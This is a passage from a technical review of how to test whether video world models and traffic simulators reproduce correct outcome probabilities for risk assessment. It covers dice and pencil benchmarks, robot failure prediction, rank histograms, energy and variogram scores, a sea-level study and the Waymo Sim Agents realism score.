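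The opening frame seems to explain part of the concentration, since it shows the die's 1 and 5 and the generated rolls tended to land on those faces. SeeDance-2.0 rolled a 2 in 3% of ordinary videos but in 60% of the videos whose prompt asked for a 2, so it could produce that outcome but seldom did by default. Other models never produced certain faces, even when the prompt asked for them.

Sadeghi and colleagues also varied the guidance scale of Cosmos3-Super, the only model that allowed it. The table gives the die results, with the floor calculated for each number of readable videos.

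| Guidance scale | Readable videos | Distance | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 32 | 17 points | 20 points |
| 1.5 | 25 | 17 | 18 |
| 3 | 31 | 34 | 16 |
| 6 (default) | 31 | 31 | 16 |
| 9 | 32 | 51 | 16 |

At a guidance scale of 1, the model did as well on average as a perfect model would, but a third of its videos were unreadable. They conclude that lower guidance can close the gap entirely. That conclusion is a little strong for 21 videos, though the trend across all the scales tested is hard to dismiss. Higher resolution and a uniform length of five seconds made little difference to the results.

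### Fifty scenarios, and the outcomes that never appear

*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of the same kind, covering 50 scenarios and eleven video models, with 50 rollouts for each model in each scenario. In 25 scenarios, the reference probabilities follow from symmetry or counting. A scenario counted towards a model's score only if at least 20 of the model's 50 rollouts were readable.

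The average distance from the reference was 31.2 points. To find how far a perfect model would be from the reference by chance, Pu and colleagues replaced every readable rollout with a random draw from the true distribution and repeated the calculation 50,000 times. The simulated perfect models averaged 8.3 points, and 99% of the averages were below 9.22. Each of the eleven models was also above the simulated range for its own set of scenarios. The best, Cosmos 3 Super, averaged 20.5 points, but a fifth of its scenarios had too few readable rollouts to be included.

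In the other 25 scenarios, such as a bowling ball hitting pins or a dog trying to reach a toy, the valid outcomes can be listed but their probabilities are unknown. These scenarios are scored by *coverage*, the share of valid outcomes that appear at least once, which is different from the coverage of a prediction interval. Coverage ranged from 42% for Veo 3.1 Fast to 72% for LTX-2.3, though the LTX-2.3 figure is based only on the 72% of scenarios that it rendered readably.

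Low coverage is a warning sign, but it has no sampling floor to compare it with. An outcome with a true probability of 2% is absent from 50 correct rollouts 36% of the time, so even a perfect model might miss some outcomes. Coverage also doesn't measure proportions, because an outcome that appears once in 50 rollouts counts as much as one that appears 25 times. Running more rollouts reveals more of the outcomes a model can already produce, but doesn't correct how often it produces them. When Pu and colleagues doubled the number of rollouts for four models, coverage rose for three of them while the distance from the reference probabilities hardly changed.

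### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

A model could match the reference in one scene by luck, so Pu and colleagues built eight pairs of scenes. In some pairs, the two scenes differ in their physics, so the outcome frequencies should differ too. In the rest, the scenes differ only in an irrelevant detail.

A pencil balanced upright should fall left half the time, and one already leaning left should always fall left. With Wan2.2, the upright pencil fell left in 16 of 49 readable rollouts and the leaning one in 27 of 46. The lean made a leftward fall more frequent, as it should, but far from certain. Irrelevant changes also affected the results. In several models, for instance, a sign beside a Galton board that suggested an outcome substantially changed the outcome probabilities.

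This may be the most useful part of the benchmark for risk assessment, because it needs no exact reference. An engineer seldom knows the true probability that a vehicle will overshoot a stop line, but a wet road should raise that probability and the colour of a parked van should not affect it.

### Attempts to repair the frequencies

Pu and colleagues first tried prompting. For each rollout, GPT-5.5 predicted an outcome and wrote a prompt asking for it. The distance from the reference increased for all four video models tested, and for MiniMax H3 it rose from 24.2 to 38.9 points. GPT-5.5's predicted outcomes were themselves 44 points from the reference. When the team instead requested outcomes in the correct proportions, the distance fell to between 11 and 18 points, although the video models produced only 38–58% of the requested outcomes. This second method can't be used to estimate a risk,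 because it requires knowing the correct proportions in advance.

They also changed how the initial noise is drawn. Independent noise samples can happen to resemble one another, so they drew them in groups of five that repel each other:

$$\tilde\epsilon_i=\sqrt{\tfrac{5}{4}}\left(\epsilon_i-\tfrac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\epsilon_j\right)$$

Each $\tilde\epsilon_i$ on its own is still standard Gaussian noise, so the probability of an outcome in any single rollout stays the same, and a frequency counted from such rollouts is still right on average. Coverage rose for all three models, from 55% to 64% for Cosmos 3 Super, and searching for unusual futures this way takes little compute. However, the rollouts are no longer independent, so the sampling floor and the chi-squared test above no longer apply.

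Fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities. Pu and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Wan2.2, each on 2,000 examples of a falling pencil. The training sets differed only in the share of pencils that fell left. Each version then generated 50 rollouts from an upright pencil and 50 from one leaning left.

| Training examples falling left | Upright pencil: left / right / unreadable | Leaning pencil: left / right / unreadable |
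|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 / 36 / 14 | 1 / 35 / 14 |
| 20% | 12 / 25 / 13 | 17 / 17 / 16 |
| 50% | 25 / 9 / 16 | 30 / 7 / 13 |
| 80% | 48 / 1 / 1 | 50 / 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 45 / 0 / 5 | 48 / 0 / 2 |
| *Correct split of readable rollouts* | *half / half* | *all / none* |

No version got both scenes right. Training on more left-falling examples made both pencils fall left more often, so the models learned a general bias toward one direction and hardly used the lean. The generated frequencies also differed from those in the training data. In the fourth version, a fifth of the examples fell right, but only one of 49 readable upright pencils did. If accidents behaved like that outcome, a model trained on them at the correct rate could still generate only a tenth as many. The 20% version had the opposite error, with 32% of upright pencils falling left, so no simple correction factor would work.

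### Repeating a real situation

In robot manipulation, researchers can test predicted outcome frequencies without knowing the true odds, because they can repeat the same task many times. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, tested 18 robot policies with 20 real trials and 50 simulated trials each. They sorted the results by success and by type of failure, such as a missed grasp or a slip. Their model had trained on 30 hours of a robot playing with objects unsupervised. Its predicted failure modes broadly matched the real ones, and its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates. Models trained on human demonstrations, which mostly succeed, tended to show the robot succeeding when it had really failed. However, with only 20 real trials, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points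 either way.

When the reference is a sample, it adds noise to the comparison. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *WorldFailBench* by running their simulator a second time from the same starting scenes. They compared runs on how often policies failed by choosing the wrong target or step and how often they failed by carrying out the right one badly. The two simulator runs differed by 6.1 points on average, while seven world models differed from the simulator by 15.9 to 33.5 points.

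The world models also predicted failures at the wrong steps of a task. When one policy had to arrange blocks by size, it failed in the simulator while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer relying on it would have tried to fix the placing movement instead of the grasp.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a policy had very different success rates. The world models underestimated the difference in 95.2% of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced the policy's actual success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven models predicted any decline, and both predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs for their steep changes, so the 95.2% figure does not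 describe scenes in general, but a risk assessment has to locate such changes.

Several other studies found world models that overstated success. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a model generated a clean lift of a milk carton even though its input specified that the robot fails to lift it. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model overstated success most where success was rare. The improved model was off by 7.1 points in a typical condition, but errors in opposite directions cancelled, so its average bias across 24 conditions was only 0.4 points. The very high correlation that Tu and colleagues found across six policies is compatible with errors of this size.

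Reducing a model's optimism is not enough to make its predictions reliable. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) replayed altered robot actions to establish which ones actually failed. On one group of tasks, a released model gave 79% of the verified failures a value above 0.5, the threshold for predicting success. Fine-tuning on such failures cut this to 30% and made the model better at telling failures from successes. On another group of tasks, only 2.5% of failures scored above the threshold, but the model also put 99% of successful attempts below it. A test therefore needs both starting points that lead to harm and starting points that don't.

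### How far the results carry over to risk

Nobody has shown that a model that misjudges how often each dice outcome occurs also misjudges how often pedestrians behave in different ways, and Sadeghi and colleagues leave the question to future work. Training videos probably contain many more people crossing roads than balls falling through pegs, so the error could be smaller for pedestrians, and it would be a mistake to apply the 31-point figure to a driving model. There is still reason to suspect a driving model, because in both settings the outcome depends on details that the camera does not record, and a model can produce convincing individual videos without getting the proportions right. The robot results, which come from tasks much closer to real use, support the same suspicion.

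The automated readers look accurate enough for these benchmarks. Sadeghi and colleagues' reader agreed with a person on 152 of 162 videos. Pu and colleagues' reader agreed with a panel of seven people on 81% of the videos where both gave a clear answer, and on 92% where at least six of the seven concurred. Errors of this size cannot turn a fair die into one that always lands on the same face. For rare events they matter far more. Suppose a reader recognises 95% of accidents and also reports an accident in 2% of safe rollouts. A true accident rate of 2% then appears as 3.9%. If $r$ is the reported rate, $s$ the share of accidents recognised and $f$ the share of false alarms, the corrected rate is

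$$\frac{r-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.0386-0.02}{0.95-0.02}=0.02$$

Estimating $s$ and $f$ takes hand-labelled rollouts of both kinds. A person should also look at every rollout that the reader reports as an accident.

Discarding unreadable rollouts is harder to defend in a risk setting, because it biases the accident rate unless videos break down equally often for every outcome. Collisions involve contact and deformation, which video models draw badly, so accidents may be unreadable more often. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rollouts are accidents, and half of the accidents are unreadable, compared with 5% of the safe rollouts. The readable rollouts then include 10 accidents and 931 safe outcomes, which gives an accident rate of 1.1% instead of 2%. It is more honest to report a range, from 1% if none of the 59 unreadable rollouts was an accident to 6.9% if all of them were. Sadeghi and colleagues calculated such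 a range for their four worst scenes. For HappyHorse's playing cards, with 12 readable videos, the distance could have been anything from 0 to 56 points. None of the six models reached the level of a perfect model overall, even when every unreadable video was counted in its favour.

Both benchmarks score only how a video ends, so a ball that passes through a peg still counts if it lands in a valid bin. Risk depends on the whole trajectory. The procedure can account for this if the outcome is defined as an event during the trajectory, such as "the car entered the pedestrian's path at any time within five seconds". The test then covers only that event, and the trajectories could still be wrong in other ways.

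Most of the models also ran with default settings, so guidance and the other adjustments described earlier may have caused some of the loss of variety. The results are therefore evidence of how the products behave in ordinary use, but only weak evidence of what diffusion models can do. This distinction doesn't matter to a buyer who cannot change the settings.

### Building a test for one's own system

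The team first chooses an event to repeat. It should come from the risk question and be reasonably common from the chosen starting point, because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would need far more trials than anyone can run. The warehouse robot on the loading dock seldom slips, so the team can put oil on the floor, replace the edge with a painted line, and count how often the robot crosses it. This tests the model's predictions for an oily floor. The team needs other records to estimate how often floors are oily.

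Suppose the robot crosses the line in 20 of 200 real runs (10%) and in 40 of 1,000 rollouts (4%), a distance of 6 points. To test whether chance could explain this distance, we can pool all 1,200 results, split them at random into groups of 200 and 1,000, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. Only about one shuffle in 1,000 gives a distance of 6 points or more, so the model understates the danger. This method requires no formula and works for any number of outcomes.

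With 200 real runs, extra model rollouts soon do little to narrow the margin of error on the difference between the model's outcome rate and the real one. If both true rates are 10%, the margin is 4.6 percentage points with 1,000 rollouts and 4.2 with an unlimited number. The budget is better spent on more real runs.

One starting situation is also too few, as HappyHorse's results for the fork and the die showed. The set should include situations where the robot nearly always stops, situations where it often fails, and pairs that differ in one respect. For example, halving the speed should sharply reduce the number of crossings, while repainting the floor should have no effect. If someone adjusts the model after seeing the results, they need to test it on new situations, because the pencil experiment shows that an adjustment that corrects one scene can make another less accurate. The test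 also has to be repeated whenever someone changes the guidance scale, the number of denoising steps or the software that identifies the outcomes.

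## Testing the joint distribution when each situation happens only once

Most dangerous situations on a road happen only once. When a particular cyclist reaches a particular junction in the rain, the recording shows what happened next but not what else could have happened. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, which sets the rules of a public competition for traffic simulators, gives this as the reason it cannot compare predicted and real distributions directly. If a model gave a pedestrian a 2% chance of stepping into the road and the pedestrian did so, the model may have been wrong, or its estimate may have been right and the unlikely outcome happened.

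Only a calibration check that pools many situations can separate these explanations. Whole futures are harder to pool because each one contains so many numbers. For example, recording two coordinates for each of ten road users, ten times a second for eight seconds, gives 1,600 numbers. A test has to reduce each future to something comparable across situations, and every way of doing so misses some kinds of error.

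### What pooling can hide

As with the pedestrians running for a bus, errors in different situations can cancel. Suppose half of all stops are on dry roads, where a car halts at the line on average, and half are on wet roads, where it halts 2 m beyond it on average, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A model that ignores the road surface can predict the overall mixture every time, so it passes any test that pools the stopping positions. It gives a 25% chance of overrunning by more than 2 m, which matches the overall frequency, but the true chance on wet roads is 50%. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) cites an example from Hamill (2001) in which the pooled test results look perfect although every forecast is biased.

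As with residuals, the remedy is to test groups of situations separately. The groups should depend only on what was known when the forecast began, not on the outcome. If a perfect model gives each pedestrian a 2% probability of stepping out, anyone who looks only at those who did will conclude that it understated the danger by a factor of fifty.

### Rank histograms

For example, two cars brake towards a narrow crossing from opposite sides. Each stops at its own line on average, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and their overruns have a correlation of 0.8 because the same wet surface affects both cars. They collide if both overrun by more than 2 m, which happens about 1% of the time. A model that predicts the cars independently gives each one the correct 2.3% chance of overrunning that far, but gives a collision a 0.05% chance.

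A *rank histogram* tests one variable at a time. For each situation, the model produces $M$ rollouts, and the test ranks the observed value among the predicted ones. If the forecast is right, the observation is like one more rollout, so each of the $M+1$ ranks is equally likely and the histogram over many situations is flat. According to *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing* (2025), a U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, a dome means they are too wide, and a slope usually means bias.

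Using more rollouts makes it easier to detect that a model omits a rare outcome. If a model omits the 2% of pedestrians who step out, their observed positions always fall in the top rank. With 9 rollouts per situation, that rank holds 11.8% of observations instead of the expected 10%, which is easy to overlook. With 99 rollouts, it holds 3% instead of 1%.

Each car's histogram is flat even if the model ignores the correlation between the cars. To test the cars together, a program reduces each future to a single number, using a rule that *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) calls a *pre-rank function*, and then ranks that number. The distance between the two overruns works well here. The cars differ too much in the independent forecast, so 87% of the observed distances fall in the lower half of the predicted ones, compared with 50% for a correct forecast.

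A flat histogram shows only that the model is calibrated for the chosen pre-rank function. *Assessing the calibration of high-dimensional ensemble forecasts using rank histograms* (2013) proposes two general-purpose pre-rank functions. One averages the ranks of all the variables. The other, *band depth*, measures how central the observation is within the set of rollouts, so it cannot show the direction of a bias. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) uses four types of histogram because no single type is enough. For a risk assessment, the most useful pre-rank function is often a measure of the hazard itself, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles during the rollout.

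### Log, energy and variogram scores

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number that depends on what happened, and an engineer averages the numbers over situations. For a whole future $y$, the *log score* is $-\ln p_\theta(y)$, the joint version of the score used earlier for single transitions. The *energy score*, which applies the CRPS formula to whole futures, needs only samples:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathbb E\|X-y\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|X-X'\|$$

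where $X$ and $X'$ are independent rollouts. The *variogram score* compares the variables in pairs:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\sum_{i,j}\left(\sqrt{|y_i-y_j|}-\mathbb E\sqrt{|X_i-X_j|}\right)^2$$

Lower values are better for all three. The table gives their expected values for the two cars. The last forecast has the right correlation but places both cars 1 m too far forward.

| Forecast | Collision probability | Log score (nats) | Energy score | Variogram score |
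|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0% | 2.33 | 0.843 | 0.154 |
| Cars independent | 0.05% | 2.84 | 0.868 | 0.364 |
| Both cars 1 m too far forward | 10% | 2.88 | 1.221 | 0.154 |

The log score penalises the two errors about equally. The energy score rises by 45% for the shift but by only 3% for the missing correlation. Outside a worked example, nobody knows the ideal score, so a value 3% above it does not look like a fault. The variogram score more than doubles when the correlation is missing, but it does not change when both cars shift together, because the difference between them stays the same. An engineer therefore needs the variogram score alongside one that is sensitive to each variable's position.

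Weather forecasts show the same pattern. *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (Buchner, Jobst and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of the two wind components at 60 German stations for 944 days. Two of the models used the same predictors for the components' means and spreads, but only one also modelled the correlation between them. Including the correlation improved the energy score by 0.03% and the variogram score by 1.1%. Of the seven models compared, a neural network had the best scores overall but the least even rank histogram. Sharp forecasts can score well even when they are somewhat overconfident, so scores do not replace calibration checks.

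The log score requires a density, and it is infinite if the model gave zero density to what happened. This occurred on three test days for some of Buchner and colleagues' models, and they removed those days from the average. Removing them is tolerable when comparing weather models, but in a risk assessment those are the cases to investigate first. The *Dawid–Sebastiani score* needs only the mean and covariance of the rollouts rather than a density, so, like the Gaussian model, it cannot detect separate modes.

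Like the CRPS, the energy score needs a correction for small ensembles. With ten rollouts and no correction, the correct forecast for the two cars scores 0.084 too high, more than three times the penalty for ignoring the correlation. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) calls the corrected versions of scores "fair". *EnScale* (2025), a system that adds local detail to climate simulations, uses the score's two expectations as a calibration check. If the forecast is right, the average distance from a rollout to the outcome equals the average distance between two rollouts. For the shifted cars these averages are 2.06 and 1.69, so the forecast clearly fails. For the independent cars they are 1.75 and 1.77, so the check barely detects the missing correlation.

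### A shuffling test on sea level

In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) found that a diffusion model scored well on the marginal distributions but poorly on the joint distribution. The model forecasts weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, from Maine to Florida, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. They trained it on data from 1993 to 2018 and tested it on 184 starting weeks from 2022 to 2025, with 500 samples per forecast.

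They compared it with *climatology*, which here means random draws from the same calendar week in the training years. These draws contain no information about current conditions, but they preserve how values at neighbouring stations rise and fall together. For each score $S$, Howard and Barnes calculated the skill $1-S_{\text{model}}/S_{\text{climatology}}$, which is positive if the model does better.

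The model had positive skill at all four lead times on the CRPS, which tests each station separately. On the energy score, its skill was positive at the shorter lead times and slightly but not significantly negative at the longer ones. On the variogram score, it did worse than climatology at every lead time. The historical draws might therefore have been more useful than the model for judging whether two ports would flood in the same week.

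To separate the joint structure from the marginals, Howard and Barnes permuted the 500 sampled values independently at each station. This leaves each station's distribution unchanged but destroys any dependence between stations, so the change in the score measures how much the dependence contributed. The model's dependence contributed barely more than climatology's under the energy score but much more under the variogram score, even though the model's overall variogram skill was negative.

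The two-car example shows how both findings can be true. If a model predicts a correlation of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.8, its variogram score is 0.211, which is worse than the correct forecast's 0.154. Shuffling raises the score to 0.364, so the learned dependence is still much better than none. If the model predicts a correlation of 0.99, its score is 0.392, and shuffling improves it. The shuffling test therefore shows whether a score responds to a model's dependence and whether that dependence helps, but not whether the dependence is correct.

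Howard and Barnes then tried to find the cause using Lorenz-96, a standard toy model of the atmosphere in which 40 variables on a ring evolve chaotically. Unlike the sea-level record, it can generate unlimited data. They trained diffusion models on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data. Five days ahead, CRPS and variogram skill both improved with more data, but variogram skill was lower at every training size. Ten days ahead, CRPS skill kept improving with more data while variogram skill stayed near zero. A linear regression with Gaussian errors behaved in much the same way.

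They also compared different kinds of ensemble five days ahead, using the ratio of variogram skill to CRPS skill.

| Ensemble | Variogram skill divided by CRPS skill |
|---|---|
| Physical equations, very small initial differences | 1.02 |
| Physical equations, spread matched to the diffusion model | 0.91 |
| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| Deterministic network started from perturbed states | 0.42–0.58 |

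Howard and Barnes conclude that the gap is a property of learned models and that more data cannot be assumed to close it.

### How far the sea-level result generalises

The negative variogram skill is the strongest evidence. The variogram score is proper, so the true distribution cannot score worse than climatology on average, and a model that scores worse over enough forecasts must be wrong somewhere.

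A gap between the two kinds of skill is weaker evidence, because even a perfect forecast can have one. Suppose a storm surge raises the water equally at two stations and a forecast predicts it perfectly, while the rest of the variation is local noise that nobody can predict. The forecast beats climatology at each station, but its variogram skill is zero because the difference between the stations is pure noise. Part of the ten-day gap in Lorenz-96 may have this harmless cause. At five days, the diffusion model clearly falls short of the physical ensemble, which serves as a benchmark.

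However, that benchmark favours the physical ensemble, which used the same equations that had generated the test data. No model of the real ocean or of real traffic has that advantage. The comparison shows that an ensemble using the exact equations gets the joint structure nearly right, but it doesn't show that an imperfect physical simulator would.

The variogram score also responds to errors at single stations. The largest deficit was between Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. Howard and Barnes suggest that the model exaggerated this correlation. But at that correlation, the difference between the stations typically varies only a fifth as much as either station's sea level. An error of that size in one station's mean would hardly affect its CRPS but would be as large as the typical difference between the two.

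The models were also small. The sea-level network had three hidden layers and was trained on about 1,350 weeks of data, and the Lorenz-96 experiments varied the amount of data but not the size of the network. A large driving model may not have the same fault. Howard and Barnes do cite some support from larger systems, in work where AI weather models exaggerated the covariances between variables enough to destabilise a forecasting system that relied on them. This evidence is a good reason for someone assessing a world model to compute a variogram score and run a shuffling test, which take little effort once the rollouts exist.

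### How many situations and rollouts a score needs

A proper score is best on average for the true distribution, but a real test has a limited number of situations. Marcotte and colleagues measured how often five common scores detect errors under realistic conditions. They created 19 kinds of error in artificial forecasts and adjusted the size of each error until the log score, computed from the exact density, detected it 80% of the time with 30 situations. They then measured how often the other scores detected the same errors with the same number of situations. A score with no information would signal an error 5% of the time.

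The table gives the detection rates for three of the errors, using the best number of rollouts for each score and averaging over different numbers of variables.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high in every variable | 77% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Correlations left out | 8% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| One mode missing | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

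The last row is the most worrying for risk assessment, because the mode that a model misses may be the one containing the accident. None of the sample-based scores detected a missing mode much more often than chance.

The more variables there are, the more rollouts are needed. When the forecast had the wrong mean in one variable, the CRPS and the energy score detected the error as well as the log score did with up to 32 variables and at least 1,024 rollouts. With fewer rollouts than variables, they detected it less than 20% of the time and would have needed about 300 situations to match the log score. Missing correlations were harder to detect. With 16 variables and more than 8,000 rollouts, the energy score detected them only about half the time. The energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of situations to match the log score.

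Marcotte and colleagues also tested solar power forecasts with 9,864 variables, 30 situations and 100 rollouts. Removing all the correlations from the forecasts would have reduced a power company's profit by 2.3%. The energy and variogram scores always detected this error, so they can work in high dimensions if the error is large enough. The CRPS detected it no more often than chance. Adding a constant to every forecast would have reduced profit by 5.1%. The CRPS always detected this error, the energy score detected it 19% of the time, and the variogram score did no better than chance.

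They advise using far more situations and rollouts than is customary. One popular electricity dataset has observations at 5,790 times, of which researchers typically use seven for testing. They also suggest combining scores with complementary strengths. *MUNDO* (Delefosse, Tavernier and colleagues, 2026) does this in training. Its model reconstructs detailed weather and fluid motion from coarse records. On some systems, training with the energy score alone produced too much fine-scale variation, so *MUNDO* added a variogram penalty on points one, two and four grid cells apart. Combining scores helps with dependence, but the benchmark gives no reason to expect it to reveal a missing mode, because each of the scores misses it.

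A more effective remedy is to reduce the number of variables before scoring. A driving model may predict 1,600 numbers, but the test can score just three quantities computed from them: the closest approach, the time when it occurs and the speed at that moment. The test then does not assess the model's other predictions, so the choice of variables has to depend on the risk question.

### Training a classifier to tell real from generated futures

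A classifier can look for errors that nobody thought to put into a score. For each situation, an engineer takes the recorded future and one rollout, and trains a network to tell which is which. The network then labels futures from situations that it has not seen. If the world model is perfect, no classifier can be right more than half the time. If it isn't, the best possible accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}$$

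where TV is the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions, averaged over situations. This works with one outcome per situation, because the classifier learns from all of them together. For the two cars, a model that ignores the correlation has a distance of 0.39, so the best classifier is right 69% of the time.

The classifier needs to see the starting situation as well as the future. The model that ignores whether the road is wet produces the right overall mix of stopping positions, so a classifier that sees only those positions is right 50% of the time. A classifier that also sees whether the road is wet can reach 74%.

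Overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare dangers. If a model omits the 2% of pedestrians who step out, even the best classifier can tell recorded futures from generated ones only 51% of the time, and distinguishing that reliably from guessing would take about 15,000 test futures. The futures that the classifier most confidently labels as real are more informative. Among 1,000 recorded and 1,000 generated futures, about 20 recorded pedestrians step out and no generated ones do, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

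An accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier is weak. One way to check is to damage some rollouts deliberately, for example by swapping one car's path between two rollouts of the same situation, and see whether the classifier can detect the damage. The opposite problem is common with video, where a classifier may reach 100% by recognising compression noise that is irrelevant to risk. Training the classifier on positions and speeds instead of pixels mostly avoids this problem.

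### Why feature distances do not test calibration

Developers of video models often report the *Fréchet Video Distance*, or FVD. A pretrained network converts each video into a list of features, and a program calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features for the real videos ($r$) and for the generated ones ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FVD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

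The distance is zero whenever the means and covariances match. If the only feature were the pedestrian's position, the single Gaussian from earlier would have a distance of zero, although it misses the danger almost entirely. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) raise a second objection in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*: the image version of this distance pools a whole test set into one mean and one covariance, so it has little sensitivity to individual cases. A model can assign futures to the wrong situations and still have a low distance. FVD is useful for finding poor video quality, but it doesn't compare predicted probabilities with frequencies.

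### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The best-known public test of predicted traffic is the competition that Montali and colleagues introduced at Waymo, the self-driving company. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded traffic. For each scene, their model has to simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, including all the road users present, up to 128.

The 2023 version scores nine features. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their angular equivalents). Three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision), and two describe the road (distance to its edge and driving off it). For each feature, a program makes a histogram of the simulated values and finds the probability that it gives to the recorded value. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the time steps and converts the result back into a likelihood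 $m_j$ between 0 and 1. The realism score is a weighted average over features and scenes,

$$\text{realism}=\frac1N\sum_{\text{scenes}}\;\sum_j w_j\,m_j$$

in which collisions and driving off the road have twice the weight of the other features. Waymo added running red lights in 2025.

The score is a sensible way to compare simulators. Random movement scored 0.155, constant speed 0.287 and the best entry 0.645. A copy of the recorded future scored only 0.722, because the method treats time steps as independent to allow a simulated car to brake a little earlier or later than the real one.

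The score tests the joint distribution only partially. The interaction features depend on several road users at once, so a model that moves each car independently will usually lose points. But each feature is scored separately, so the score doesn't measure whether the short distances occur at high speed, or whether a dangerous condition occurs in one long spell or many brief ones. With only 32 rollouts per scene, even a perfect model will also often miss a rare outcome.

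The final score also handles rare events poorly because it averages likelihoods over scenes rather than their logarithms, and an average of likelihoods is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose collisions occur in 2% of similar scenes. A model that correctly gives each scene a 2% chance of a collision has an expected likelihood of $0.02\times0.02+0.98\times0.98=0.961$. A model that never produces a collision scores higher, at 0.98. Several entrants did add steps to their systems to remove collisions. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that this could trim the tail of the distribution, and that the recordings contain few examples from that tail.

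A model can also score high on realism and still have too many accidents. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than a model that learned mainly by practising against copies of itself, which scored 0.725.

According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is holding no formal competition in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open. Outside researchers Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) propose additional measures in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*. They count abnormal behaviour among all moving road users, while the official realism score covers only selected ones. Their measures include the share of scenes with a collision, a vehicle off the road or a traffic-light violation, and they count staying stopped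 at a green light as a violation.

The realism score can favour abnormal behaviour. In one example from the CRAFT paper, a recorded car slows down, probably for an obstruction that the sensors did not capture, and disappears from the data after about four seconds. One simulator copied the braking, left the car standing in the middle of an empty road, and scored 0.612 for realism. CRAFT, the paper's own method, kept the car moving and scored 0.510.

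CRAFT reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, while the realism score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute that fall to a trade-off between copying the recordings and behaving sensibly, but one example isn't enough to tell how much of it the trade-off explains. Some improvement in collisions and traffic violations is expected because CRAFT learned from automatic labels for both. The comparison with the recordings matters more for risk assessment. The same method of detecting collisions finds them in 5.2% of recorded scenes, so the simulators produce too many, though producing none would also be unrealistic.

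### An ordered test plan

1. Choose a few quantities that determine the harm, such as the closest approach or whether both cars overrun. Choose the groups of situations too, using only information available at the start, and write both down before looking at any results.
2. Set aside test situations by whole drives or days. A hundred starting points from one drive are not a hundred independent situations, so margins of error should come from resampling blocks of neighbouring cases. Howard and Barnes used blocks of three weeks.
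3. Find out what the test can detect. Take one rollout from each situation as a pretend outcome, so that the correct forecast is known. Then damage the remaining rollouts by deleting the dangerous futures, shifting all positions or shuffling one road user's path between rollouts. If the planned scores do not notice, add situations or rollouts, or reduce the number of variables.
4. Plot a rank histogram for each variable in each group. Correct any bias or wrong spread before testing dependence, because marginal errors also affect the joint scores.
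5. Plot rank histograms of the joint hazard quantities, with at least 100 rollouts per situation if the danger is rare.
6. Calculate the fair energy score and the variogram score, and the log score if the model provides a density. Compare each with a simple reference, such as recorded futures from similar situations.
7. Shuffle the rollouts between variables and score them again. If the score improves, the model's dependence is doing harm. If it gets worse, compare the original score with the reference before accepting the dependence as good enough.
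8. Train a classifier on situations and futures together, and watch the recorded futures that it most confidently identifies as real. Look for a kind of event that the rollouts lack.
9. Compare the predicted and observed numbers of each dangerous event within each group. If the model's probabilities for 5,000 pedestrians add up to 10 and 100 stepped out, the model understates the danger tenfold, however good its other scores are.

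## Testing and correcting rare extremes

Comparing predicted and observed numbers of dangerous events works only if some of those events have happened. If a car overruns a stop line by more than 20 m once in 100,000 stops, there is a 78% chance that a set of 25,000 recorded stops contains no such case. A model trained on that set can predict ordinary stops well and still be wrong by orders of magnitude about how often the worst ones happen. A test on another 25,000 stops would probably not reveal the error.

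Training makes this worse because the loss is an average over recordings, and common cases dominate it. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (Zhao, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tail gets so little reliable signal that it depends on noise in the last training steps. One saved version of a model may cut the tail short, while another from the same run produces unrealistic extremes. Many generators are also mathematically limited in the tails they can produce.

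### Why smooth generators have light tails

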